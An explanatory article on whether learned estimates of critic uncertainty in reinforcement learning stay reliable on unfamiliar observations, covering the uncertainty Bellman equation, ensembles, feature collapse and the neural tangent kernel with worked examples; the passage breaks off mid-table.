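# How reliable are learned estimates of critic uncertainty on unfamiliar observations in reinforcement learning?

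## What does it mean for a critic to be uncertain, and what counts as a novel observation?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns how to act from the rewards it receives. Many agents contain a critic, a neural network that predicts how much reward will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. Critics make errors, and since the 1990s researchers have built agents that also estimate how large those errors may be. An agent can use the estimate to explore situations where its predictions are poor, avoid them, or hand control to a person. The estimate matters most in situations that the training data don't cover, but it is learned from the same data as the critic.

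### The critic and how it learns

At each time step the agent observes a state s, such as the joint angles of a robot or the pixels of a game screen, and picks an action a. The environment returns a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, π, which gives each action a probability in each state. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead is worth 8.1 now.

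The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected value of that sum when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A critic is a learned approximation of it. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the true Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

The expectation E averages over the next states the environment may produce and the next actions the policy may choose. Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns this equation into a training rule. Suppose the critic predicts 6 for the current state and action, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 10 for the next step. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so training pushes the prediction of 6 upwards. Most of that target comes from the critic's prediction for the next step, so any error in that prediction enters the training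 data.

An actor-critic agent has a second network, the actor, which represents the policy. The agent repeatedly acts and stores what happened, adjusts the critic towards its TD targets, and adjusts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment during training. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where the data would be the treatment histories of real patients and it would be unacceptable to let a partly trained policy experiment on them.

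### Noise and lack of data

Predictions of future reward can be wrong because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because there is too little data (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only the second kind. Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference with a submersible looking for treasure. Turning left takes it through strong currents, and 90 of its 100 dives that way reached the treasure. It has turned right only once, and found the treasure. Another hundred dives to the left would not make the next one any more predictable. On the right, a single success is about as consistent with a true success rate of 95% as with one of 70%, so a few more dives would greatly improve the estimate.

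A critic predicts an average, so noise in single outcomes is not an error in the critic. If turning left has a 90% chance of finding the treasure, which is worth 10, and everything else is worth nothing, the best prediction for turning left is 9, although no single dive returns 9. In *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Luis Goncalves (2025) defines value uncertainty as the spread of a policy's value across all the environments that remain plausible given the data, weighted by their probabilities. The policy has a single value in each environment, because computing it averages over all the noise there. The spread therefore excludes that noise, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

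### The next step and everything after it

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of three rooms. It has walked from the first room to the second, and from the second to the third, a thousand times, always with the same result and a reward of 0. The third room has a lever that the agent has never pulled. Pulling it ends the episode and gives a reward of either 10 or 0, which are equally likely given the data.

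| Room | Possible values of going on and pulling the lever | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0 or 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 0 or 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| First | 0 or 8.1 | 4.05 | 4.05 |

In the first room, the agent can predict the next room and the next reward perfectly, so its local uncertainty (its epistemic uncertainty about a single step) is zero. Its value uncertainty, however, is as large as the predicted value, even though a count of past visits would show nothing unusual about the room.

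Value uncertainty also depends on the policy, as well as the place. A policy that never pulls the lever has a value of exactly 0 from every room, with no uncertainty. Zanger, who calls local uncertainty "myopic" and value uncertainty "cumulative", makes the same point with a logbook of 151 dives, 50 of which began to the left and 101 to the right. An agent looking for new treasure should still begin to the right, even though that first move is better known, because the unexplored water lies beyond it. The agent learns something new only if it then leaves the recorded routes.

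The two quantities are linked by a recursion much like the Bellman equation. Luis Goncalves proves that, under certain assumptions, the variance U of the value satisfies

U(s) = γ² · u(s) + γ² · E[U(s′)]

where u is a suitably defined local uncertainty. The discount factor appears squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². In the corridor the variance falls from 25 to 20.25 to 16.4, whose square roots are the standard deviations in the table. The assumptions are strong: no state may occur twice in an episode, and evidence about one state and action must carry no information about another. Neural networks are useful precisely because they violate the latter. The definition of u matters too. In a small worked example from the thesis, an earlier definition by Zhou and colleagues gives a variance of 21.3 where the correct figure is 15.7, an overestimate of 36%.

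### Four kinds of novelty

It is more useful to define a novel observation as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning poorly covered by the data used to train the critic and its uncertainty estimator, than as one the agent has never visited. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) points out that this coverage depends on the algorithm. An offline agent trains repeatedly on its whole dataset, including bad trajectories. An off-policy agent trains on a mixture of older and newer experience from a buffer. An on-policy agent trains only on recent data from its current policy, so a state it saw often in early training can become novel again once the policy has moved elsewhere and the network has overwritten what it learned.

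**Unseen actions in familiar states** cause problems during training. The TD target contains the critic's prediction for the action that the current policy would take next, and an offline dataset may have no example of that action in that state. The critic then extrapolates, and the actor, which is trained to choose actions with high predictions, drifts towards actions the critic overrates. An online agent could correct the error by trying the action, but an offline agent copies the error into its next targets. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a standard actor-critic method learned offline to control a simulated running robot. Performance rose and then fell sharply as training went on, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which distinguishes the problem from ordinary overfitting.

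**Unseen states** cause problems after training, when one poor action takes the agent to a state the data do not cover, where it is more likely to err again. For a policy that imitates perfect demonstrations over H steps, with an error rate of ε on states like those in its training data, Levine and colleagues cite a worst-case bound on mistakes that grows with H²ε. If the agent can also collect correct actions for the states it reaches, the bound grows only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor.

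**Corrupted observations** misrepresent an unchanged environment, as when a camera has dead pixels or a joint sensor drifts. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, test agents on completely random states and on real states with noise of increasing strength. How uncertain the critic should be is less obvious here. The true value of the situation has not changed, but the agent can no longer tell which situation it is in, so high uncertainty seems sensible. Luis Goncalves treats observation noise as a separate problem, in which the agent must infer a hidden state from a history of observations.

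**Changed dynamics** are hard to detect when the observations still look familiar. A robot with a worn motor, for example, starts from the same joint angles as a healthy one. If an estimator takes only the current observation and action as input, it must return the same number for both robots, however it was trained, because the inputs are identical. Its estimates can differ only later, if the altered physics carry the robot into unfamiliar positions or if its input includes recent history. Charpentier and colleagues include altered transition dynamics among their tests, but a good result on such a test may only show that the estimator works on unseen states.

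### Exploration, caution and the price of an underestimate

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several critics separately and measure how much their predictions differ. Suppose three critics predict 8, 10 and 12 for an action, giving a mean of 10 and a population standard deviation of about 1.63. Luis Goncalves adds λ times the standard deviation to the mean, with λ positive for exploration and negative for caution. With λ = 1 the upper confidence bound is 11.63, and with λ = −1 the lower confidence bound is 8.37. Suppose all three critics predict 9.5 for a second, well-tried action, so both its bounds are 9.5. An agent that maximises the upper bound takes the uncertain action because 11.63 is greater than 9.5, while an agent that maximises the lower bound takes the familiar one because 9.5 is greater than 8.37.

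Exploration of this kind can greatly reduce the number of dives an agent needs. Zanger's submersible comes from Deep Sea, a standard test problem in which only an unbroken run of moves to the right leads to the treasure. At a depth of 25 moves, an agent that steers randomly would need about thirty million dives on average to reach it, while one that steers towards untried actions needs a few hundred.

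An underestimate of uncertainty removes that advantage and goes undetected. If the critics predict 7, 9 and 11 for another untried action, whose true value is 15, the upper bound is 10.63, so the agent tries the action and learns how good it is. If all three critics predict 9 instead, the bound is 9, so the agent stays with the action it values at 9.5 and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. An overestimate leads to some wasted visits, but the data from those visits then reduce it.

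This failure has been known since the method began in 1998, when Dearden, Friedman and Russell replaced each entry in a table of Q-values with a probability distribution in *Bayesian Q-learning*. They found that a simple update, which treats the predicted future reward as if the agent had observed it, narrows the distributions too fast and lets the agent settle on poor strategies. A more careful update averages over the possible future rewards. In a maze of 264 states, when the agent chose actions by the expected value of the information they would bring, the careful update earned an average of about 1,100 in the second half of training and the simple update 660. When the agent chose actions by sampling from its distributions instead, the careful update earned 122 and the simple update 176. Each method had ten runs, with large variation between them, so the diagnosis rests more on their analysis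 than on the scores. A 1999 follow-up, *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration*, which went online in 2013, placed the probabilities on whole environments and derived the distribution over Q-values from them, which is essentially the definition that Luis Goncalves uses.

Underestimating uncertainty is more dangerous for a cautious agent. If the critics all predict 10 when they should predict 8, 10 and 12, the lower bound rises from 8.37 to 10 and beats the familiar action's 9.5. The agent then takes an untested action whose true value may be 2. The actor makes such errors more likely because it searches for the highest bound, and so tends to find actions where the critic's prediction is too high and the uncertainty too low. Levine and colleagues argue that caution therefore requires much better estimates than exploration does. An explorer needs only a range of plausible values that includes the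 good behaviour, even alongside a lot of bad behaviour, while an offline agent needs to know how far to trust each prediction. Overestimating uncertainty also hurts a cautious agent, because it then refuses actions that would have worked.

Bykovets and colleagues describe another use, in which high uncertainty prompts the agent to ask a human or switch to a simple hand-written policy. If the agent underestimates its uncertainty, it does neither, and the person in charge doesn't find out that there was a decision to make.

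All of these uses need uncertainty that is low on well-covered inputs and high on novel ones. Charpentier and colleagues ask for roughly this. They want epistemic uncertainty to fall as an agent trains for longer in one environment, and to be greater in environments that are very different. But an estimator could meet both conditions by flagging everything new. If the corridor is repainted, a good critic may still be right about every room, and an alarm there would only make a cautious agent useless. So the uncertainty also has to track the critic's actual error. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge the tension between flagging new environments and generalising to them, and they record reward and uncertainty together as the disturbance grows. Reward is still only a proxy for the critic's error, since an agent can act well on badly wrong predictions. Measuring the error itself requires letting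 the agent act from the novel state and comparing the rewards that follow with the critic's prediction.

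## Why can an uncertainty estimate be low on inputs the agent has never seen?

An agent with few states can keep a table with one uncertainty value for each state and action, and each entry keeps its high starting value until the agent visits it. A neural network has no separate entries, so each training step changes its output on many inputs, including inputs outside the data. Its estimate for an unseen input therefore depends on how the network generalises. Training usually starts from an equation that links the uncertainty at one step to the uncertainty at the next.

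### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, start by drawing an environment at random from those that remain plausible given the data. Its average rewards μ̂ and transition probabilities P̂ determine the Q-values of a fixed policy (without discounting, for now):

Q̂(s, a) = μ̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s′) · Q̂(s′, a′)

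The sum runs over all next states and actions. Different draws give different values of Q̂, and the variance of Q̂ across draws is the value uncertainty. If the reward is independent of everything that follows, its variance simply adds to the variance of the sum. Inside the sum, each product can be split into two parts, where a bar marks an average over draws:

P̂Q̂ − P̄Q̄ = (P̂ − P̄)Q̂ + P̄(Q̂ − Q̄)

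The term with (P̂ − P̄) comes from not knowing where the action leads, and the term with (Q̂ − Q̄) from not knowing what the next state and action are worth. If P̂ and Q̂ are independent, the two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add as well. O'Donoghue and colleagues then simplify with two upper bounds. They replace Q̂² by the square of the largest possible value, Q_max, and they replace the square of an average by the average of the squares, which is never smaller. With the discount factor restored, the result is the uncertainty Bellman equation:

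U(s, a) = u(s, a) + γ² · E[U(s′, a′)]

u(s, a) = Var(μ̂) + Q_max² · Σ Var(P̂) / P̄

Here u is the local uncertainty. The solution U is never smaller than the true variance of the value. The proof works backwards from the last step of an episode.

The proof assumes that average rewards lie in a known range, in addition to the earlier conditions that states never repeat and share no evidence. If episodes have a fixed maximum length, adding a clock to the state prevents repeats. With a table of independent entries, the local uncertainty is then at most a constant divided by the number of visits.

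The equation adds variances, whereas many exploration methods add a bonus proportional to the standard deviation at each step. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that leads to one uncertain reward with an action that leads to a chain of ten, each with a tenth of the variance. Both have the same total uncertainty, but summing standard deviations makes the chain look √10, or about 3.2, times as uncertain as it is. In their simulation, an agent with such a bonus took much longer to learn that the single reward was better.

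The equation can still overestimate the variance. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two states, whose values are independent and each have a variance of 25. Without discounting, the action's value is the average of the two, so its variance is 12.5. The equation gives 25 because it averages the variances and doesn't account for independent errors partly cancelling.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) removed this excess in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* by redefining the local uncertainty, u, which gives the exact recursion quoted earlier for the corridor. They define u as the variance of the next state's average value, with the next state drawn from the averaged transition probabilities, minus the variance that would remain on average if the agent knew which environment it was in. In the two-state example, u is −12.5, which brings the total down to the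 correct 12.5. The negative value is a correction to the next step's term, and this correction disappears when the environment and the policy are both deterministic. In the table-based version of Deep Sea, the treasure-hunting test described above, the exact equation led to less wasted exploration than the looser bounds, over five runs per setting.

### Training a network to solve the equation

O'Donoghue and colleagues gave a standard game-playing network a second output for U. After each step, they move that output towards the target

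y = u(s, a) + γ² · U(s′, a′)

where U(s′, a′) comes from the same network. This is TD learning with uncertainty in place of reward. To choose an action, the agent adds random noise to each predicted value, scaled by the square root of U, and takes the highest total. On 57 Atari games, this raised the median score from 79% of a human expert's to 95%, and to 126% when targets accumulated uncertainty over 150 steps. The scores show that the estimates are useful for exploration, but they don't show whether the estimates are correct on unseen inputs. The theory does not settle that either. States recur in these games, the policy keeps changing, and the network solves the equation only approximately, which is why O'Donoghue and colleagues place the method "firmly in the territory of heuristic".

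Luis and colleagues use several learned models of the environment, one critic for each model, and a separate network called the U-net. The U-net's target has the same form, with a local uncertainty computed from the models and critics. They set negative local uncertainties to zero. A final function makes the U-net's output positive, and they penalise negative values entering that function. They found this penalty essential in tasks with sparse rewards, where the network otherwise collapsed.

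The U-net's training target can itself be too low. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) report in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, an extended version of the same work, that the computed local uncertainty averaged only about 0.001 in many environments. The computation measures how much the critics' average prediction varies across the next states that the models predict. If one critic predicts 5 + x in state x and another predicts 5 − x, the average is 5 everywhere and the local uncertainty is zero, although at x = 4 the critics predict 9 and 1. Luis and colleagues therefore use the variance of the critics' predictions instead, which is 16 at that point. This counts some uncertainty more than once, since the critics' disagreement already reflects later steps, but it gives the U-net a signal large enough to learn from.

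### The loss covers only visited inputs

Both methods compare the network's output with a target only on inputs from the training data, real or simulated. For example, suppose an uncertainty estimator outputs w·a + b for an action a, starting with w = 0 and b = 10, so its estimate is high everywhere. The agent tries the actions −1, 0 and 1 many times, and gradient descent trains the estimator to output 1 on them. This lowers b to 1 and leaves w at 0, so the estimate also falls to 1 for actions the agent has never tried, such as a = 10.

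The average squared error is the mean of (w·a + b − 1)² over the three actions. Because the actions sum to zero, its gradient is 2(b − 1) with respect to b and (4/3)w with respect to w. Since w starts at zero, it stays there, and only b changes. With a learning rate of 0.1, b falls from 10 to 8.2, then 6.76, and approaches 1. A table that stored a separate estimate for each action would still have 10 for a = 3, but here that estimate equals b and falls with it, even though the agent has never tried that action.

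Starting from a higher value would not help, since the only straight line that passes through 1 at all three actions is the constant 1. A more flexible estimator can be high at a = 3, but fitting the data doesn't require it to be. For example, an estimator could have an added term c·(a³ − a), which is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Training on those actions doesn't change c, so c keeps its initial value and the trained estimator outputs 1 + 24c at a = 3. The output is 10 when c = 0.375, 1 when c = 0, and −1.4 when c = −0.1, although a variance can't be negative. The training loss is zero in all three cases.

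Real networks behave like the flexible estimator. In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) set the final bias of ten small networks to 3, so that all started with high outputs, and trained them on the same few points. Away from those points, the trained networks differed greatly from one another, and their outputs did not reliably stay high. These outputs represent values rather than uncertainties, but the regression problem is the same.

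Sometimes the estimate is consistently too low on unfamiliar inputs. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) train a network to output a novelty score of about 1/√n for a state visited n times. They generate a new list of random +1s and −1s at each visit, and the network learns to predict the average list for each state. With more visits, more of the random signs cancel, so the predicted average shrinks. However, on a state very different from all the training data, where the score should be 1, the output tends to be close to 0, which is the correct score for a state visited infinitely many times.

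An uncertainty estimate still depends on generalisation if it comes from a learned probability model instead of being learned directly. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, points out that such a model can treat a new state as familiar even though its rewards may be quite different, or treat a trivially altered state as new. Which happens depends on details of the model that are hard to control.

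### Underestimates spread backwards

A low estimate on an unseen input can also lower the estimates for other inputs, because the training target contains U(s′, a′), and the agent may never have tried the next action a′ in state s′. In the corridor, for example, the agent has never pulled the lever. The correct variance for pulling it is 25, but the network might output 1 because no training example covers that action.

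Walking from the second room to the third involves no local uncertainty, so with γ = 0.9 the second room's target is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, when it should be 20.25. The first room's target is 0.66, when it should be 16.4. The agent has visited both rooms a thousand times and the network fits its targets there perfectly, so neither the amount of data nor the training loss reveals the error. With γ = 0.99, about 60% of the shortfall in standard deviation remains 50 steps before the lever, so a longer horizon does little to reduce the error.

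How long the mistake lasts depends on how the agent gets its data. In the algorithm of O'Donoghue and colleagues, a′ is the agent's next action, so the next update trains the network on it and can correct the estimate. But the agent favours actions with high uncertainty estimates, so it is less likely to choose an untried action whose estimate is low. An offline agent never gets that correction, although its policy may select the lever in every target. The U-net has a milder version of the problem, because it trains on a limited number of simulated steps and the action that follows the last step may not appear among them.

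One remedy is to add optimism outside the network. Rashid and colleagues use

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

where N is the number of visits and C and M are positive constants. An untried action has N = 0 and receives the whole of C, whatever the network predicts. They use Q⁺ in the training targets as well as for choosing actions, so the promise of the lever reaches the second room and the agent has a reason to go back there. This depends on having sensible counts, and in large state spaces two images are rarely identical. On the game Montezuma's Revenge, they counted heavily shrunken images instead, which means deciding in advance which differences matter. Other methods correct the learned estimate itself: Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search puts a floor under it with a separate novelty measure, and Wasserstein Actor-Critic also trains it on made-up unfamiliar inputs.

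### Novel observations with familiar features

The local uncertainty u also has to come from somewhere. O'Donoghue and colleagues compute it from the last layer of the critic. The earlier layers turn a state into a list of numbers, its features φ(s), and the last layer multiplies them by weights to predict the value of each action. If the features are fixed, the last layer is an ordinary linear regression, and statistics provides a formula for the variance of its predictions:

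u(s, a) = β² · φ(s)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(s)

The matrix Φ has one row for each time the agent took action a, containing the features of the state it was in, and β sets the scale. If every state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the formula reduces to β² divided by the number of times the agent took action a in the state.

Because the agent computes this score instead of learning it, the score can rise on unseen inputs. In the linear example above, with features (1, a), one visit to each of −1, 0 and 1, and β = 1, the score is 0.83 at a = 1 and 4.83 at a = 3. However, O'Donoghue and colleagues compute the score only on visited inputs, as part of the target for U. The agent compares actions using the network's output for U, so a high score at a = 3 does not affect its choice.

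The score can also be low on a new input because the earlier layers give it the same features as a familiar one, a problem known as feature collapse. Suppose a network has two features, and the agent has taken an action 100 times in states with features (1, 0) and once in a state with features (0, 1). With β = 1, the scores are 0.01 and 1. If the camera now shows something entirely new, and the earlier layers also turn it into (1, 0), its score is 0.01, as if the agent had taken the action there 100 times. No calculation on the last layer can separate the two cases, because that layer receives the same input in both. Weak features can also produce a low score. A new image that barely activates the network, with features (0.1, 0.1), scores 0.0101.

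O'Donoghue and colleagues regard some of this merging as an advantage. A network trained to play well learns to represent the small ball in the game Breakout and to ignore a change of background, so its uncertainty should reflect differences that matter to the task. That is the right behaviour for the repainted corridor, but the network learns which differences matter from its training data. If a robot has only driven on dry floors, nothing in training teaches the earlier layers to represent water, so they may ignore it as they ignore new paint and give a wet floor the same features as a dry one.

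One reply is to make the feature extractor preserve distances, so that different inputs cannot end up with the same features. It should satisfy

L₁ · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, with L₁ greater than zero. A network can meet this condition if each layer adds a limited correction to its input, x + g(x), where g changes by at most a fraction c of any change in x. Each layer then keeps at least 1 − c of the distance between two inputs. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth: with c = 0.5, ten layers may keep as little as 0.1% of the original distance.

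Preserving distances between inputs isn't enough if the output layer is still linear. Suppose the features are (1, a), which distinguish every action, and the agent has tried a = −1 and a = 1 fifty times each. The formula gives an uncertainty of (1 + a²)/100, which is 0.02 at the two actions the agent has tried and only 0.01 at a = 0, which it has never tried. A straight line through two well-measured points is well determined halfway between them, but the true value may not be linear, and the formula doesn't account for that. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found a similar problem with neural networks in a regression test, where the disagreement within an ensemble of ten networks collapsed between clusters of training points. The output layer therefore also has to respond to distance, for instance by comparing each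 new input with the training inputs.

The usefulness of an extractor that preserves distances also depends on how distance is measured. A new background changes raw pixels far more than a displaced ball does, so an extractor that preserves pixel distances loses much of what O'Donoghue and colleagues liked about learned features. Ordinary distance is a more plausible guide to similarity for joint angles and other compact descriptions of a state.

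### Uncertainty in every weight

Feature collapse is possible because the last-layer formula treats the earlier layers as known. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, instead estimate uncertainty in all of the network's weights. They first treat the critic as predicting a distribution over returns (the discounted sums of reward that single episodes produce), centred on its value estimate. They then approximate the plausible weights by a normal distribution around the trained ones, with covariance

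(1/n) · F⁻¹

where n is the number of samples and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the fit to the data depends on each weight. To get the uncertainty of a value, they draw several sets of weights from this distribution and measure how much the predictions vary.

A weight has a narrow distribution if small changes in it would spoil the fit, and a wide one if the training data hardly involve it. Predictions vary widely on a novel input that relies on weights with wide distributions. For small changes in the weights, the variance is approximately g(x)ᵀ(nF)⁻¹g(x), where g(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to all the weights. This is the last-layer formula with g(x) in place of φ(x). Two inputs with identical final features can still have different gradients in the earlier layers, so the method can distinguish inputs that a last-layer estimate cannot. It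 may still fail to do so, because the gradients of a novel input may also resemble those of the training data.

Schmitt and colleagues ran a random policy for 100 episodes in a 30-by-30 Deep Sea grid and compared the estimated uncertainty of each state with its number of visits. Uncertainty fell as visits rose, and was much higher in states with no visits at all. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The standard version of Deep Sea presents the agent's position as a grid of zeros with a single 1, so an unvisited position uses input weights that no data have trained. Camera images are a much harder test because every observation uses nearly all the weights. The test also relies on visit counts, which would be a poor guide to value uncertainty in the corridor.

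It explored as well as an ensemble of 20 networks on a suite of 468 small tasks, with a twentieth of the parameters. Schmitt and colleagues got this result with units that always pass on some gradient. Exploration performance dropped dramatically with the more common ReLU units, which have zero gradient for negative inputs. They suspect that the zero gradients interfere with the estimate of F. They also keep only the diagonal of F, because the full matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, and so treat the errors in different weights as independent.

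### Value functions must cover unseen futures

Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, argue that simplifications of this kind make value uncertainty wrong in general. Many methods draw a set of weights θ and treat the resulting critic Q_θ as a plausible value function. If the spread of these critics is to represent uncertainty about the environment, it has to be consistent over time:

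Var[Q_θ(s, a)] = Var[E[r + γQ_θ(s′, π(s′))]]

The variances are over θ, and the inner expectation is over rewards and next states. There is a corresponding equation for the mean. Flennerhag and colleagues prove that if either equation fails, the corresponding estimate is biased for any distribution over environments. The right-hand side includes next states that the agent has never visited, so each sampled critic must generalise correctly beyond the data.

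Flennerhag and colleagues also show that the estimates must be biased if only n weights vary, as in a last-layer method, and more than n + 1 state-action pairs have distinct average predictions and nonzero TD errors. For a last layer with 512 weights, 514 such pairs are enough, and most tasks contain far more. They conclude that accurate estimates need a full joint distribution over all the weights, and that distributions that treat the weights as independent are inadequate. That would include the diagonal approximation of Schmitt and colleagues.

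The theorem proves that a bias exists, which rules out exact uncertainty estimates, but it doesn't give the bias's size or direction. Nearly every practical critic meets the theorem's conditions, including critics whose uncertainty estimates work well enough to guide exploration.

Their alternative is to measure disagreement about TD errors. For an observed step from s to s′ with reward r, each critic in an ensemble has the error

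δ = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a)

and the standard deviation of δ across the critics is the uncertainty signal. Biases that persist from one step to the next mostly cancel. If the average prediction is 10 too high in both states and γ = 0.99, the average TD error is off by only 0.1. The bias need not be constant. For the average, it is enough that it has the same sign in both states and is less than about twice as large in the next one. The variance needs further conditions of this kind.

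Conditioning on an observed step also makes the signal a measure of a form of local uncertainty. In the corridor, suppose one critic predicts that the lever is worth 0 and another predicts 10, and each critic's values for the earlier rooms are consistent with its prediction for the lever. When the agent walks from the first room to the second, the critics value the first room at 0 and 8.1 and the second at 0 and 9. Both TD errors are zero, so the signal is zero, although the value uncertainty in the first room is large. If the agent pulls the lever and receives 10, the TD errors are 10 and 0, and the signal appears. Flennerhag and colleagues add the signal to the reward and train a separate set of exploration critics on the total, which carries the signal back to earlier states.

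Flennerhag and colleagues compared methods on Deep Sea grids of 10 to 50 moves, in a deterministic version and one where moves sometimes fail at random. Methods that act on sampled value functions did well on the deterministic version and much worse on the random one, while the TD-error method was at or near the best possible score on both. They read the drop as evidence of the bias, though random failures also make the task harder in other ways. In a more controlled comparison, they kept the agent the same but replaced disagreement about TD errors with disagreement about values, and that version did worse. The TD-error method still needed critics that start out different and stay different. Without a fixed random function added to each critic, it did not reach full performance on Deep Sea, however large the exploration bonus.

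The signal also requires a reward and a next state, so the agent cannot compute it for an action it has not taken. To decide whether to try such an action, the agent relies on its exploration critics, which have been trained only on the steps it has observed. Rashid and colleagues describe the same problem with exploration bonuses in general. A bonus raises the predicted value of actions the agent has already tried, but whether it also raises the predicted value of untried actions depends on how the network generalises.

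## Do separately trained critics disagree where they have no data?

An agent with several critics can use the spread of their predictions as an uncertainty estimate, so it doesn't have to train a network to output one. Training pulls the critics towards common values on the inputs in the data. On other inputs their initial differences may survive, which would make disagreement high where the agent has the least data. Whether this happens depends on the initial weights, how the network generalises, and whether each critic learns from its own predictions or all of them learn from a common target.

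### Bootstrapped DQN

In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) gave DQN, a standard game-playing agent, several critics that share their early layers. Each critic has its own "head" after those layers, which outputs its own Q-values and learns from its own TD targets. Each head can also train on its own random share of the agent's experience, an idea taken from the bootstrap, a statistical technique that recomputes an estimate on random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and follows it until the end.

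This leads to useful exploration as long as one head overrates an action the agent has never tried. The head's TD targets carry the high value back to earlier states, so the agent goes to try the action the next time it follows that head. In chain-shaped environments with the large reward at the far end, learning time grew slowly with chain length. A variant that picked a new head at every step did not scale this way because it rarely followed one plan for long enough. On 49 Atari games, an agent with ten heads reached human-level scores about 30% faster than ordinary DQN.

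The resampling turned out to matter little. Results on the game Breakout were similar whatever share of the data each head received, so Osband and colleagues gave every head all the data on Atari. The heads then differed only because they had started with different random weights and learned from their own targets, which may have amplified the initial differences. Osband and colleagues were surprised that this was enough, and warned that it "will not work in all situations". (One later remedy adds a fixed random function to each critic.)

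### Why initial differences survive

The flexible estimator described earlier, with its added term c·(a³ − a), shows how different initial weights can lead to different predictions after training. Suppose three such critics start with c equal to −0.1, 0 and 0.1. After training on the actions −1, 0 and 1, they agree on those actions, but at a = 3 their predictions differ from the fitted line by −2.4, 0 and 2.4. At a = 0.5, another untried action, they differ from it by less than 0.04. Without the cubic term, the critics would agree everywhere, even far from the data.

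For very wide neural networks, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) gives a general formula. The kernel compares two inputs x and z through the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights:

Θ(x, z) = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(z)

It measures how much a training step on z changes the prediction for x. In the limit of infinite width, Θ is the same for every random initialisation and stays constant during training. Let X be the training inputs, y their targets, and Q₀ the network's output before training. After training on the squared error, the prediction is

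Q(x) = Q₀(x) + k(x) · (y − Q₀(X)), where k(x) = Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹

The vector k(x) has one weight for each training input. If the initial outputs average zero and all critics have the same targets, the variance across an infinite ensemble is

Var[Q(x)] = E[(Q₀(x) − k(x) · Q₀(X))²]

The critics disagree at x to the extent that their initial outputs there can't be reconstructed from their initial outputs on the training data. If x has no kernel similarity to the training data, k(x) is zero and the critics keep all of their initial spread at x. With a single training input, an initial variance of 1 at both that input and x, and a similarity of 0.9 between them (for both the kernel and the initial outputs), the variance at x after training is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, a standard deviation of 0.44. With a similarity of 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.14.

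Critics can disagree little about a novel observation because the network treats it as similar to a familiar one, or because a combination of several familiar inputs reproduces it, as may happen between clusters of data. Disagreement is also small everywhere if the critics' outputs hardly differ before training, for example because the designer scaled down the last layer.

The variance doesn't depend on the targets y, so critics trained on widely varying rewards disagree exactly as much on a new input as critics trained on constant ones, although the first group is probably less accurate there. The formula also assumes that the critics fit the data exactly, so one visit to an input removes all disagreement about it, even if its reward is noisy and one sample is a poor estimate of the average. Resampling the data is meant to correct this second problem.

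Even with infinitely many members, an ensemble can give lower uncertainty estimates than Bayesian inference. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) compares an approximation of the ensemble's covariance with the Laplace approximation, a standard Bayesian method, for classification networks. If the initial outputs vary in line with the tangent kernel, the Bayesian method always gives greater uncertainty.

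### Separate targets and shared targets

In TD learning the targets contain predictions, so the designer of an ensemble has to decide whose predictions to use. With independent targets, each critic learns from its own prediction for the next step:

yᵢ = r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

With a shared pessimistic target, every critic learns from the same conservative value estimate, such as the ensemble's minimum or its mean minus its standard deviation. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that shared targets were the more common choice in both online and offline methods.

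For example, in the corridor from earlier, suppose three critics predict 0, 5 and 10 for the lever the agent has never pulled, and the policy is to walk to the lever and pull it. The shared target below uses the mean minus one standard deviation, with γ = 0.9.

| | Independent targets: predictions | Standard deviation | Shared target: predictions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
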